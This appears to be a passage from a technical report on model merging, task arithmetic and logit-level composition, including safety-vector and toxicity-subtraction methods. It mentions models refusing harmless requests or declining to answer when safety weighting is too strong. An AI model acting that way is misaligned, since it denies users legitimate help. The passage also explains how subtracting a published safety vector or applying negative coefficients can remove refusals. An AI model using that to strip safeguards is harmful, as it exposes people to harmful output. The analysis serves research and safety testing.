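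Damirchi and colleagues try to subtract only the part of the weight change that is particular to toxicity. For each layer, they take the matrices of weight changes from the toxic model and another fine-tuned model, and find the directions that each matrix can produce. If $U_i$ holds those directions for model $i$, then $P_i = U_i U_i^T$ projects any vector onto them. They then look at the eigenvalues of $P_1 P_2$, which are the factors by which it shrinks particular directions. The eigenvalue is 1 for a direction that both models share, 0 for a direction that only one of them has, and in between, the squared cosine of the angle between the models' closest directions.

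The method counts a direction as shared if its eigenvalue exceeds 0.85, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 23 degrees. Projecting the toxic model's changes onto the shared directions gives the shared part, and the remainder is the unique part. This works only if the changes occupy some, but not all, of the available directions. If a square matrix of changes has full rank, its columns span the whole space and every direction counts as shared.

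For Llama 2 7B, they made toxic task vectors from two datasets, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. They then removed the parts shared with seven unrelated tuned models, including one trained on physics and several on general instructions. The last column below is the average of four tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Method | ToxiGen (lower is better) | RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | Reasoning and knowledge |
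|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unedited | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole task vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 or 34.7 |

The paper describes the result on ToxiGen as 47% less toxicity. The edited model's score fell by 47 percentage points to 32.1, which is a relative reduction of 59%.

Subtracting the whole vector lowered the score on the control tests by 4.4 points. Subtracting only the unique part lowered it by 1.2 or 1.7 points, depending on which toxic dataset the vector came from. Scores on some individual tests fell further. With one of the two vectors, the score on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, fell from 48.1 to 44.4. Model Surgery, which finds and edits the rows of weights most closely linked to toxicity, kept slightly more of the model's abilities.

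It is less clear how much of the advantage over plain subtraction comes from separating the parts. The scores for the other methods are from the earlier paper on Model Surgery, so the toxic vectors and coefficients may have differed. Plain subtraction also worked reasonably well on RealToxicityPrompts, where it cut toxicity by two thirds. The paper's comparison of different pools of unrelated models is better evidence. As the pool grew, stronger subtraction lowered scores on the control tests less, as expected if a larger pool helps identify more of what toxic text has in common with ordinary text.

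If the threshold is too high, the method treats shared directions as unique, and strong subtraction quickly damages other abilities. But at 0.8, it treated some of the toxic part as shared, and toxicity stayed higher.

Subtracting one tuned copy from another trained on contrasting examples also cancels the changes they share, as *DExperts* does with logits. The base weights cancel too, so $\tau_1 - \tau_2 = \theta_1 - \theta_2$. Wang, Zhou and colleagues apply this subtraction to writing style in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*. They add the difference between the weights of models trained on opposite styles to a base model, and adjust the style's intensity through the coefficient.

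### Adding back lost safety

Even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, a problem that ALIGNBEAM addresses by mixing outputs. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, instead add a safety vector to the weights, in a method they call RESTA. They write the weights after tuning as

$$\theta_{\text{tuned}} = \theta_{\text{safe}} + \tau_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

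where $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the original safe model, $\tau_{\text{task}}$ is the useful change and $\lambda$ is the amount of safety that tuning removed. Adding $\gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$ leaves a loss of $(\lambda - \gamma)\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$, which is zero if $\gamma$ equals $\lambda$.

To compute $\delta_{\text{safe}}$, Bhardwaj and colleagues make a deliberately unsafe copy of the safe model by training it on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtract the copy's weights from the original's. Training on so few examples changes the model's safety but leaves most of its general ability alone, so the difference mainly reflects safety. The more obvious choice, subtracting the untuned base from the safe model, would also include everything the model learned about being helpful.

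They tested this on five versions of Llama 2 7B Chat, three tuned on instructions in different languages, one on code and one on mathematics. They used $\gamma = 0.5$ throughout. GPT-4 judged the responses, and the table gives the percentage it judged harmful, averaged over the five models.

| Tuning method and test | Before adding the vector | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters, CATQA | 33.57 | 12.17 |
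| Adapters, three other benchmarks | 18.59 | 5.14 |
| All weights, CATQA | 22.16 | 4.34 |
| All weights, three other benchmarks | 9.16 | 1.55 |

The researchers took the 100 questions behind the safety vector from CATQA, their own set of 550 harmful questions, so the other benchmarks are a fairer test. Harmful responses on those benchmarks fell by 72% and 83%. The vector also reduced harmful responses on Vietnamese and Chinese versions of CATQA, by 17 to 26 points. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the models kept most of their performance on the tasks they had been tuned for.

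They also tried using DARE to drop 30% of the task's weight changes before adding the safety vector. This helped in several cases, especially with adapters. They suggest that it leaves more room for the safety vector to act.

RESTA depends on two assumptions that a developer cannot easily check. The first is that $\gamma$ matches the amount of safety that tuning removed, but a fixed value of 0.5 cannot match every model. If $\gamma$ is too low, some harmful behaviour remains, and if it is too high, the model may refuse harmless requests. The second is that all tuning weakens safety in the same direction in weight space. If tuning weakened refusals in another way, adding the vector compensates for the loss without reversing it, and the model may still comply with some harmful requests.

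The arithmetic also works in reverse. Subtracting the safety vector from the original safe model gives exactly the unsafe copy, so a developer who publishes the vector also publishes a way to remove the model's refusals. Anyone who has a toxicity vector and the coefficient can add back what the developer subtracted and recover the original weights. Harmful responses became rarer on the particular sets of questions tested, but none of the averages above reached zero.

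## Measuring interference between components

All the methods so far rely, to some degree, on the components' effects adding up. Interference is the difference between how the composite behaves and what adding the components' separate effects would predict.

### When components cannot interfere

Kumar and colleagues prove that full addition works perfectly if each component differs from the base model only at its own positions in the response. Suppose the positions divide into separate sets, one for each component and one for the base, and component $i$ changes only the tokens in its own set, independently of the tokens elsewhere. The composite $p_0 \prod_i p_i/p_0$ then follows component $i$ on its set and the base at the remaining positions.

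This holds because at most one component differs from the base at any position. Every other component's ratio to the base is 1, so the product reduces to $p_0 \cdot p_i/p_0 = p_i$.

In their example, the base model copies a string of letters, one component replaces every A with B, and another replaces every C with D. The second component copies each A just as the base model does, so the composite writes B in its place. Kumar and colleagues trained small models on a version of this task in which A becomes K and M becomes B. The composite made both replacements correctly in every unseen string they tried.

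In the same example, the components conflict if one changes A to B and the other changes A to C. Suppose every model gives each unintended letter the same tiny probability. B and C then have equal scores, and the composite picks between them at random. If the second component instead gave B a tenth of the probability that the base does, the composite would write C ten times out of eleven. The result depends on the ratio of two tiny probabilities, and training does little to make those probabilities accurate.

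When the condition holds, the scores at each position already sum to 1 before renormalising. For two components in general, the sum is

$$z_t = \sum_s \frac{p_1(s)\,p_2(s)}{p_0(s)} = 1 + \mathrm{Cov}_{p_0}\!\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}, \frac{p_2}{p_0}\right)$$

This number is above 1 where the components tend to favour the same tokens and below 1 where they tend to favour different ones. In the three-token example from the start of the report, it is 0.49. Recording it at every step shows where the components overlap. A value of 1 does not rule out overlap, because agreement on some tokens can offset disagreement on others.

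A second theorem lets each component's positions depend on the text so far. In a trigonometry proof, two components might each apply a different identity when the current expression requires it, as long as no step requires both. A third theorem extends the result to features such as writing style, which affect every position. But its proof leaves out the normalising sums, so it covers only the whole-text product, not the token-level product the method uses.

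*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* has a matching condition for weights, which divides up the inputs instead of the positions. If $D_i$ is the set of inputs that belong to component $i$, and these sets do not overlap, the merged network must satisfy

$$f\Big(x;\ \theta_0 + \sum_j \lambda_j \tau_j\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\ \theta_0 + \lambda_i \tau_i) & \text{if } x \in D_i \\ f(x;\ \theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ is in none of the sets} \end{cases}$$

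On a mathematics question, the merged network must behave as if the developer had added only the mathematics task vector. This condition does not allow an input to belong to two tasks, but a request for a program that solves an equation belongs to both mathematics and code.

### Two components on Gemma 2 2B

The mathematics and code components for Gemma 2 2B, described earlier, do not meet the ideal condition. If their effects on test scores were additive, the composite's score would equal the sum of the two components' scores minus the base model's score. The fifth column below gives this prediction.

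| Benchmark | Base | Code component | Mathematics component | Predicted | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 16.3 | 16.7 | 25.5 | 25.9 | 24.2 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 3.7 | 24.4 | 13.4 | 34.1 | 30.5 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 33.9 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 37.0 | 39.4 |

The code component scored the same as the base model on GSM8K, yet including it lowered the composite's score by nine points. A component can therefore interfere on a test where it seems to have no effect by itself.

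On HumanEval+, the code and mathematics components both improved on the base. The composite beat the code component by six points, but its gain over the base was 3.6 points less than the sum of the two components' gains. The shortfall is only about 6 of the benchmark's 164 problems, so it could be chance. Scores also may not add up even when logits do, because a benchmark counts only whether the whole answer is right.

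When combinations of more than two components failed, they often produced what looked like a complete program followed by gibberish. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this happened because the components would have ended the output at different points, but they did not test this explanation.

### A measure based on probabilities

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, compare next-token probabilities instead of test scores. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on separate tasks and measured the interference between two task vectors, $\tau_a$ and $\tau_b$, in five steps:

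1. They rescale the task vectors to the same length, so that a pair does not seem free of interference merely because its changes are small.
2. They build networks with weights $\theta_0 + \alpha\tau_a + \beta\tau_b$ on a 7-by-7 grid, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each going from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2. The 36 networks in which both coefficients are above 0 are the merges.
3. For each prompt, they take the logits for the first token of the response and predict the merge's logits from the networks that contain only one of the task vectors: $\ell_{\text{add}} = \ell_{\alpha,0} + \ell_{0,\beta} - \ell_{0,0}$.
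4. They compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the merge's actual probabilities and the predicted ones. This is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint.
5. They average this over the prompts and the 36 merges, then divide by the average divergence between the merges and the base model.

The result is the interaction ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{mean of } \mathrm{JSD}(p_{\alpha,\beta},\, p_{\text{add}})}{\text{mean of } \mathrm{JSD}(p_{\alpha,\beta},\, p_{0,0})}$$

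The prediction in step 3 adds the logit shifts in full. For the earlier network with two weights, it would be $3x$, while the merged network gives $4x$. $R$ therefore measures how much adding weights differs from adding logits, not whether adding logits works well. The Gemma composite added logits directly, so its $R$ would be zero, even though it lost nine points on GSM8K.

Zhu and colleagues compared two merges that share a code component. The table gives $R$ for each on four kinds of prompt, averaged over three training runs.

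| Prompts | Code + mathematics | Code + safety | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.5% | 8.5% | 6.0 (4.1 to 7.9) |
| General instructions | 1.7% | 9.3% | 7.6 (5.6 to 9.7) |
| Safety | 4.2% | 6.2% | 2.0 (−0.03 to 4.1) |
| Mathematics | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.1 (−0.8 to 0.9) |

On code prompts, the safety component interfered with the code component much more than the mathematics component did. On mathematics prompts, the two merges were indistinguishable. The difference on code prompts also appeared in Qwen2.5 0.5B and 7B, in Llama 3.1 8B, and after tuning all the weights instead of adapters. It ranged from 4.4 to 9.5 points.

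The ratio varied even more with the prompt in other merges. For safety and translation, it was 3.8% on mathematics prompts and 38.7% on summarisation prompts, so a single figure for a pair of components means little without the prompts used to measure it.

As a baseline, the researchers also merged the code component with a random change of the same length, which gave a ratio between 0.1% and 0.5%. Two code components from different training runs gave a ratio of 9.3% on code prompts, higher than the ratio for code and safety. Merging two versions of the same skill pushes the network twice as far in a similar direction, and its output does not change in proportion, so a high ratio does not necessarily mean that the two components were trained for conflicting purposes.

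Before training components for summarisation and translation, Zhu and colleagues predicted which new pairs would interfere more. All eight of their main comparisons came out as predicted when they averaged over six kinds of prompt, but only four did on code prompts alone and only three on mathematics prompts alone.

### How the prompt format changes the result

Zhu and colleagues next tested the merges on 60 public code prompts in three formats. With plain prompts, the difference between the two pairs was 6.9 points. It fell to 0.3 points in the Alpaca template, a fixed frame of instructions used in training the components. In ChatML, a chat template not used in their training, it rose to 12.5 points, although the researchers had predicted that it would shrink there too.

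Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, traced the drop in the ratio to its denominator, the merge's divergence from the base. The training template increased this divergence from 0.025 to 0.32, while the numerator, the merge's divergence from the additive prediction, did not shrink. A numerator of 0.002, for example, would give a ratio of 8% with the first denominator and 0.6% with the second.

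The components had learned to respond to this template, so it also brought out much more of the change their developers wanted. This made the same interference smaller relative to that change, although both papers describe the result as the template hiding interference. A tester should therefore report both divergences as well as their ratio. The effect also depended on the number of components. Under the same template, the ratio was 0.3% for two task vectors and 82% for six.

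Benchmarks usually put each question in an instruction template. If the same template was used in training, a tester may find almost no relative interference in a merge, even though the merge shows plenty when users type plain prompts or the final product uses another template.

Code benchmarks were also inconclusive. Zhu and colleagues had the models write programs for HumanEval+ and MBPP+, then compared the merges' scores with the sum of the components' effects, as in the Gemma table. The gap between the two pairs was 4.1 points on HumanEval+, with an interval from −2.4 to 12.6, and −0.15 points on MBPP+. These results are compatible with either no difference in interference or a moderate one.

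This measure has a limitation too, because it covers only the first token. When the researchers scored whole reference answers, the difference between the pairs was 3.7 points on public code prompts and 1.9 points on public mathematics prompts. For the first token alone, the difference on the mathematics prompts was 0.4 points.

### Interference and merge collapse

Some merges lose most of an ability that their components had, which researchers call merge collapse. Zhu tested whether interference inside the network causes it. At any layer, the interaction is the part of the merged network's intermediate values, or hidden state, that the components' separate effects do not explain:

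$$h_{ab} - h_a - h_b + h_0$$

Subtracting the interaction from the merged network's hidden state leaves only each component's separate effect. In a working merge of models fine-tuned for code and safety, subtracting it in the later layers made the output closer to additive, but subtracting it in the early layers had no effect because the layers that followed rebuilt it almost exactly.

Removing the interaction did little or nothing to repair merges that had collapsed. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing it at the last layer did not change the code score. On a 7-billion-parameter model, removing it recovered at most 4% of the loss. The damage evidently came from the changes the components made separately, and adjusting the coefficients did affect it.

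The interaction ratio also did not help in choosing a merging method. Zhu compared four methods, including TIES and DARE, against the same additive prediction. The ratio varied by at most 0.015 between them, while their performance scores varied by 0.6 to 0.9. Ranking the methods by the distance between the merge's hidden states and the components' gave the correct order, or nearly so, on both models.

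Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, found a link between hidden states and collapse. They fine-tuned each of eight models separately on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, then merged each model's eight components with five methods. Plain averaging lost 14% to 29% of the components' accuracy, depending on the model.

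The losses varied widely across tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B, plain averaging lowered accuracy on sentiment classification only from 96.0% to 94.5%. On WNLI, a small test of pronoun understanding with two possible answers, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 19.7%, far worse than guessing. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, all five merges scored 63.2%, about what a model would get by always answering no. In these cases, merging seems to have mixed up the tasks' answer rules as well as reduced skill.

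The merging method affects the loss more than Cao and colleagues' analysis suggests. They found a highly significant effect for the task and none for the method, but for Llama 3.1 8B the average loss was 22% with plain averaging and 66% with DARE.

They then merged all 28 pairs of the Qwen2.5-3B components and looked for measures that tracked the loss. Four measures of conflict between weight changes, including how often the changes had opposite signs, showed no significant correlation with any method's losses. The distance between the components' hidden states on the same inputs correlated significantly with the losses for every method except DARE. The researchers computed this distance from the last layer, using only five examples per task.

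Simple geometry gives one reason why this distance might matter. If two components' hidden states are a distance $\Delta$ apart, a merged network's hidden states must be at least $\Delta/2$ from one of them, whatever the merging method. Cao and colleagues prove this as a lower limit of $\Delta^2/4$ on the worst mean squared distance. They also prove that, if hidden states mix linearly when weights do, some average keeps the distance at or below

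$$\frac{d}{2(d+1)}\,\Delta^2$$

where $d$ is the number of values in a hidden state. The paper's introduction presents this second figure as a lower limit as well, but the theorem makes it an upper limit. Neither figure limits accuracy directly, because a network whose hidden states lie halfway between two components' may still answer correctly.

As a practical test, the researchers took a group of eight adapters in which one task had lost 71% of its score and replaced that task with one closer to the others. The worst loss in the group fell to 18% with one replacement and 19% with another. Removing the worst-affected task would have lowered the worst loss anyway, so the test is weak evidence for choosing components by distance.

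### Predicting a collapse from the weights

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, try to predict collapse before anyone builds the merge. For each weight, they compute the variance of the $K$ components' changes:

$$I = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \tau_k^2 - \bar{\tau}^2$$

Here $\bar\tau$ is the average change. If two components change a weight by +3 and −2, the variance is 6.25. If both change it by +3, the variance is zero. The score for a merge is $c\sqrt{\bar{I}/K}$, where $\bar{I}$ is the average variance over the weights and $c$ is the coefficient that multiplies the average task vector. Computing the variances for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor.

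The researchers applied the score to 22 merges from four model families. Seven were destructive, meaning that the merged model's evaluation result was more than 10 points below the base model's or that it could barely predict ordinary text. Five of the seven had scores above the chosen threshold of 0.0019, and none of the 15 harmless merges did. The researchers predicted 14 outcomes before running the evaluations and got 12 right. Both errors were destructive merges that they had expected to be harmless, out of five destructive merges in this group.

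One of those errors was a merge of Qwen2.5-Coder with Coder-Instruct, an instruction-tuned version of the same model. Their weight changes are nearly identical, so the variance is tiny. The merge applied roughly half of the change they share, and its average score was 39.3, compared with 68.1 for the base model. A merge can therefore collapse with almost no disagreement between its components, and the variance does not capture this kind of failure. This fits Zhu's finding that the damage lies in the separate changes.

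The size of the changes may explain much of the score's success. Lee and colleagues report that the components' total squared change, and the square of their average change, separated destructive from harmless merges about as well as the variance did. Sign conflict, which TIES tries to resolve, tended to be higher in the harmless merges than in the destructive ones. All seven destructive merges came from the Qwen2.5 family, so the threshold may not suit models whose weights have a different scale.

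An experiment with two new components shows that a merge can get worse even as its parts improve. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, merging them did no harm. Lee and colleagues then raised the learning rate fivefold and continued training for up to another billion tokens. Each component got better at predicting text in its own field, but the merge scored 20.3 points below the base model, as they had predicted.

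### Repair by shrinking the merge

For merges above the threshold, Lee and colleagues propose a repair called PRISM. It averages the task vectors, then moves every change in a layer towards zero by a fixed amount and removes any change smaller than that amount. The amount is

$$\lambda = \sqrt{2\,\bar{I}\,\log n}$$

where $\bar{I}$ is now the layer's average variance and $n$ is its number of merged weights. With 100 million weights, $\lambda$ is about six times the typical disagreement, so very few changes survive. If fewer than 0.1% would, PRISM lowers $\lambda$ to keep about that many.

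The main test merged Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics and code components.

| Model | Average of six tests | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics component | 61.5 | 83.8 | 53.6 | 34.1 |
| Code component | 64.8 | 82.4 | 41.4 | 59.8 |
| Plain average | 49.5 | 23.0 | 5.8 | 13.4 |
| TIES | 61.1 | 65.8 | 24.6 | 17.7 |
| PRISM | 67.8 | 82.4 | 30.2 | 51.2 |

PRISM avoids the collapse, but largely by keeping the weights close to the base model's. Its total change to the weights is only 2.2% as long as the plain average's, and the base model alone averages 68.0 on the same six tests. On MATH-500, PRISM scores far below both components.

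Lee and colleagues checked this with a control that shrank the plain average evenly to the same length. The control averaged 68.1. On a separate run of HumanEval, the base scored 62.8, the control 62.2 and PRISM 65.9. PRISM solved about five more problems than the base and was also ahead on three related code tests. PRISM may therefore keep a little of the components' coding skill, but a developer who needs both skills at full strength would do better to keep the components separate.

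### Two mathematics vectors that did not add

Closely related components can interfere badly, but a task vector trained for one subject can also improve accuracy on a related one. *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection* (Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) trained task vectors for two branches of mathematics on Gemma 3 4B. Adding the number-theory vector to 14 of the model's 34 layers, with a coefficient of 0.8, raised accuracy from 29.6% to 39.4% on number theory and from 61.3% to 67.0% on algebra.

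Adding a second vector, for counting and probability, with a coefficient of 0.5 reduced the gain in number theory. With both vectors at 1.0, the model did no better at number theory than the untouched model, and its algebra score fell to about 50%.

Lei and colleagues suggest that the two vectors partly overlap in weight space. If so, the merge may have overshot along the directions they share. The number-theory vector alone already began to lose accuracy at a coefficient of 1.2. Trying smaller coefficients for both vectors would show whether the problem is overshooting or a real conflict, but the paper does not report such a test.

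### A test procedure

Testing every pair of components is not enough if the composite contains more than two. Zheng and Allen-Blanchette, in *Beyond Pairwise*, examined 24 small image classifiers and found that even when all the pairs in a group of three merged well, the three failed to merge well together over 90% of the time. The figure may be lower for language models tuned from one base, but the six-component result above suggests that the problem is not limited to image classifiers.

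A developer can test a composite for interference as follows:

1. **Compare the components before combining them.** For a merge, compute the size of each task vector, their variance and the distance between the components' hidden states on the same inputs. Large values are a warning. Small ones do not clear the merge, as the two Coder models showed.
2. **Test the base, each component and the full composite on the same questions.** Run each component at the strength it will have in the composite. For two components, compare the composite's score with the sum of their scores minus the base's. For $K$ components, subtract the base's score $K-1$ times.
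3. **Include tests outside each component's speciality.** The code component's effect on GSM8K became visible only in the composite.
4. **Repeat the tests in every prompt format that users will meet.** Include plain prompts and at least one template that the developer did not use in training.
5. **Measure the probabilities as well as the scores.** For a merge, report the divergence from the additive prediction and the divergence from the base separately. Zhu and colleagues also recommend a control pair that shares one component, because an absolute value is hard to interpret. For a composite that adds logits, record the normalising sum $z_t$ instead.
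6. **Add the components one at a time and read complete responses.** Check that they end where they should, since a composite can finish a correct answer and then continue with nonsense.
7. **If the composite fails, lower all the coefficients together.** If performance recovers while the components' skills remain, the changes were too large. If it recovers only as the composite approaches the base model, the components probably do not belong in one merge, and the developer should try routing or training on mixed data.

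## Setting the coefficients and testing what they control

A coefficient is a usable control if raising it moves the intended behaviour steadily in one direction and leaves other behaviour roughly unchanged. Both conditions must also hold on prompts the developer did not use to choose the coefficient. Researchers check this with a sweep, measuring behaviour at a series of coefficients. In published sweeps, the intended behaviour often changes as hoped, but other behaviour usually changes too.

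### What the theory guarantees

Take a base model $p_0$ and add a logit offset at strength $\alpha$. Write $s(y)$ for the logarithm of the expert's probability for a complete response $y$ divided by the anti-expert's. The whole-text composite is then $p_\alpha(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{\alpha s(y)}$. For any measurable quality $Q$ of a response, such as its length or truthfulness, differentiating the average gives

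$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\alpha[Q] = \mathrm{Cov}_\alpha(Q, s)$$

The covariance is positive when the responses that the offset favours tend to have more of the quality. If $Q$ is $s$, the covariance is a variance, which is never negative, so raising $\alpha$ never lowers the average of $s$. But $s$, like the implicit rewards described earlier, includes any bad habits from tuning, so a higher average does not guarantee that the intended behaviour improves. The covariance also depends on the prompt and on the composite's current responses, so raising $\alpha$ can increase a quality at first and then reduce it.

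If tuning was perfect, the composite at strength $\alpha$ is the model that tuning with a penalty of $\beta/\alpha$ would have produced. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a token-level approximation of this relation to change the penalty after training. The relation is not guaranteed to hold for token-level products or merged weights, so a developer has to test them.

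### Offset strength in proxy tuning

In their study of proxy tuning, Liu and colleagues multiplied the offset by a strength $\alpha$:

$$\tilde{\ell} = \ell_L + \alpha\,(\ell_S^+ - \ell_S)$$

They varied $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 2.0 and measured how many open-ended TruthfulQA responses were truthful and how many were informative. Truthfulness rose throughout the range, while informativeness peaked at 0.4 and then declined. They suggest that a little tuning helps the model address the question, while too much makes it decline to answer, which avoids false claims but gives the user no information.

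The trade-off was smooth, so a developer can choose a point on it. But a developer who measured only truthfulness would have picked 2.0, the highest strength tested, without noticing the loss of information.

### Negative weights in multi-objective decoding

Shi and colleagues tested much more extreme settings in MOD, using the "better" and "safer" Alpaca-7B components from their safety experiment. The weights always summed to 1, but the safer component's weight could be negative, which pushes the composite away from that component. Reward models scored the responses on both qualities, and higher scores are better. The table also gives the change from the row above.

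| Weights (better, safer) | Harmlessness | Change | Helpfulness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | −8.26 | – | 7.28 | – |
| 2, −1 | −11.96 | −3.70 | 7.45 | +0.17 |
| 3, −2 | −13.47 | −1.51 | 8.59 | +1.14 |
| 4, −3 | −13.78 | −0.31 | 8.68 | +0.09 |
| 5, −4 | −14.88 | −1.10 | 7.49 | −1.19 |

Equal changes in the weights did not produce equal changes in behaviour. Harmlessness fell at every step, but more than half of the total drop came in the first. Helpfulness rose from 7.28 to 8.68 and then dropped to 7.49.

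Large weights of opposite sign also make the output depend on very small probabilities. Suppose both components give one token a probability of 50%, while another token gets 1% from the first component and 0.1% from the second. At weights of 2 and −1, the common token scores five times as high as the rare one, but at 5 and −4, the rare token scores 200 times as high as the common one. Such small probabilities are often inaccurate, so a composite with large opposing weights can easily promote tokens that make no sense.

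Shi and colleagues point out that this effect doesn't require training an unsafe model, because tuning for a reward also teaches a model what the reward ranks lowest. Users who can set a coefficient can therefore reverse an objective, including a safety objective. A company that offers such a setting has to reject out-of-range values on its own servers, because users can bypass a limit in the interface by sending requests directly. If the company publishes the components, it can no longer enforce any limit.

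Positive weights can also have uneven effects. An equal mix of three Tülu models wrote worse code than any of the three alone. Shi and colleagues say this experiment demonstrates precise control, but they tested only three settings.

The evidence for control is better when every coefficient is between 0 and 1. In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation Yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2025) averaged the weight changes of several models and measured how the text changed. Varying the coefficients changed all the controlled attributes predictably, and most attributes had little effect on one another. Some pairs affected each other more, so a developer still has to check each combination.

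### Between the base and the tuned model

The simplest merge has one coefficient, $\lambda$, which sets how much of the tuning to keep:

$$\theta_\lambda = \theta_0 + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_0)$$

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, used such merges to make tuned models less overconfident. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 70%. To measure this, they grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

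$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, and the ideal expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Tuning made the ECE much higher in all seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models compared on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. On graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90% without a matching gain in accuracy.

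The table gives results for Gemma 3 12B. Higher is better in every column except ECE.

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval (following instructions) | MATH, hardest level | ToxiGen safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
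| 1 (tuned) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

The merge with a coefficient of 0.5 was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either original model and had half the tuned model's calibration error. Merges also gave more varied responses and, at the best setting, predicted the distribution of human survey answers better than either original model. Hu and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a default that works well across benchmarks, but at 0.5 the model lost about half of the instruction-following ability that tuning had added.

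A value of 0.9, which removes the last tenth of the tuning, barely changed instruction-following and mathematics, but it lowered the ToxiGen safety score from 86.4 to 58.2, losing about two thirds of the improvement from tuning. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with a drop from 82.8 to 58.1. Gemma's score was nearly identical at every setting from 0 to 0.5. The test may have reached its lower limit there, so the flat score does not show that toxicity had stopped changing.

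Other abilities can drop just as abruptly. At a coefficient of 0.9, Llama 3.1 8B was slightly more accurate than the tuned model on a reasoning test, and its calibration error fell from 0.198 to 0.074. But its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 73.0 to 39.2.

For Qwen2.5-7B, linear merges scored 43.3 on IFEval at a coefficient of 0.3, 27.0 at 0.4, 50.1 at 0.5 and 32.7 at 0.6, while MMLU-Pro accuracy changed by less than a point. A developer who tested only 0.3 and 0.5 would have missed these swings. Spherical interpolation, which gives nearly the same weights as linear merging when two models are this close, produced a steady rise over the same range. The swings may therefore come from how the researchers built or tested the linear merges.

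If calibration is the only problem, temperature scaling is an alternative. It divides the logits by a constant chosen on labelled examples before computing the model's confidence. Hu and colleagues note that this cannot improve accuracy and needs labelled data for each task. But applying it only to the reported confidence leaves the model's responses, including its refusals, unchanged.

### Is the base model a safety floor?

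Hu and colleagues argue that merging a tuned model towards its base adds no new risk when the base is already public. They call the base the "safety floor" and say that any merge of the two models is at least as safe as the base alone.

The paper's results do not support this. All nine Qwen merges had lower ToxiGen safety scores than the base model, between 57.8 and 59.3 compared with 60.3. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge on which lower scores are safer, all nine Gemma merges scored between 57.2 and 58.8, above both the base model's 56.2 and the tuned model's 56.4. These differences are small and may be noise. But the paper's main finding is that a merge can be more accurate than both of its parents, and nothing in the arithmetic prevents a merge from being more harmful than both.

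The argument also treats safety as a single scale, but a harmful response requires a model that both does not refuse the request and is skilled enough to make the response useful. The Gemma base model often does not refuse, but it follows few instructions. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the merge follows instructions almost as well as the tuned model, but its safety score is much closer to the base model's, a combination neither parent has. ToxiGen and WMDP do not measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, so the study does not test the most relevant risk.

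Even if the floor existed, it would settle only whether publishing a merge adds to the risks in the world. A company that replaces its tuned model with a merge needs to know whether the merge is less safe for its users than the old model, and here it is less safe on toxicity. Hu and colleagues advise rigorous safety testing before anyone uses such a merge.

### Extrapolating past the tuned model

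If moving from the base model to the tuned one improves behaviour, moving further in the same direction might improve it more. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, tested this with a method called ExPO. It starts from a model $\theta_0$ after supervised fine-tuning and a model $\theta_1$ after further training on human preferences, and computes

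$$\theta_2 = \theta_1 + \alpha\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

For small steps, the change in quality is roughly $\alpha$ times the slope of quality at $\theta_1$ in the direction $\theta_1 - \theta_0$. Extrapolation therefore helps if training stopped before the peak. For example, if $\theta_0 = 0$, $\theta_1 = 1$ and quality is $-(\theta - 1.3)^2$, the best $\alpha$ is 0.3. At $\alpha = 0.6$, quality is the same as at $\theta_1$, and with any larger $\alpha$ it is worse. If training had already reached the peak, every extrapolation would make the model worse.

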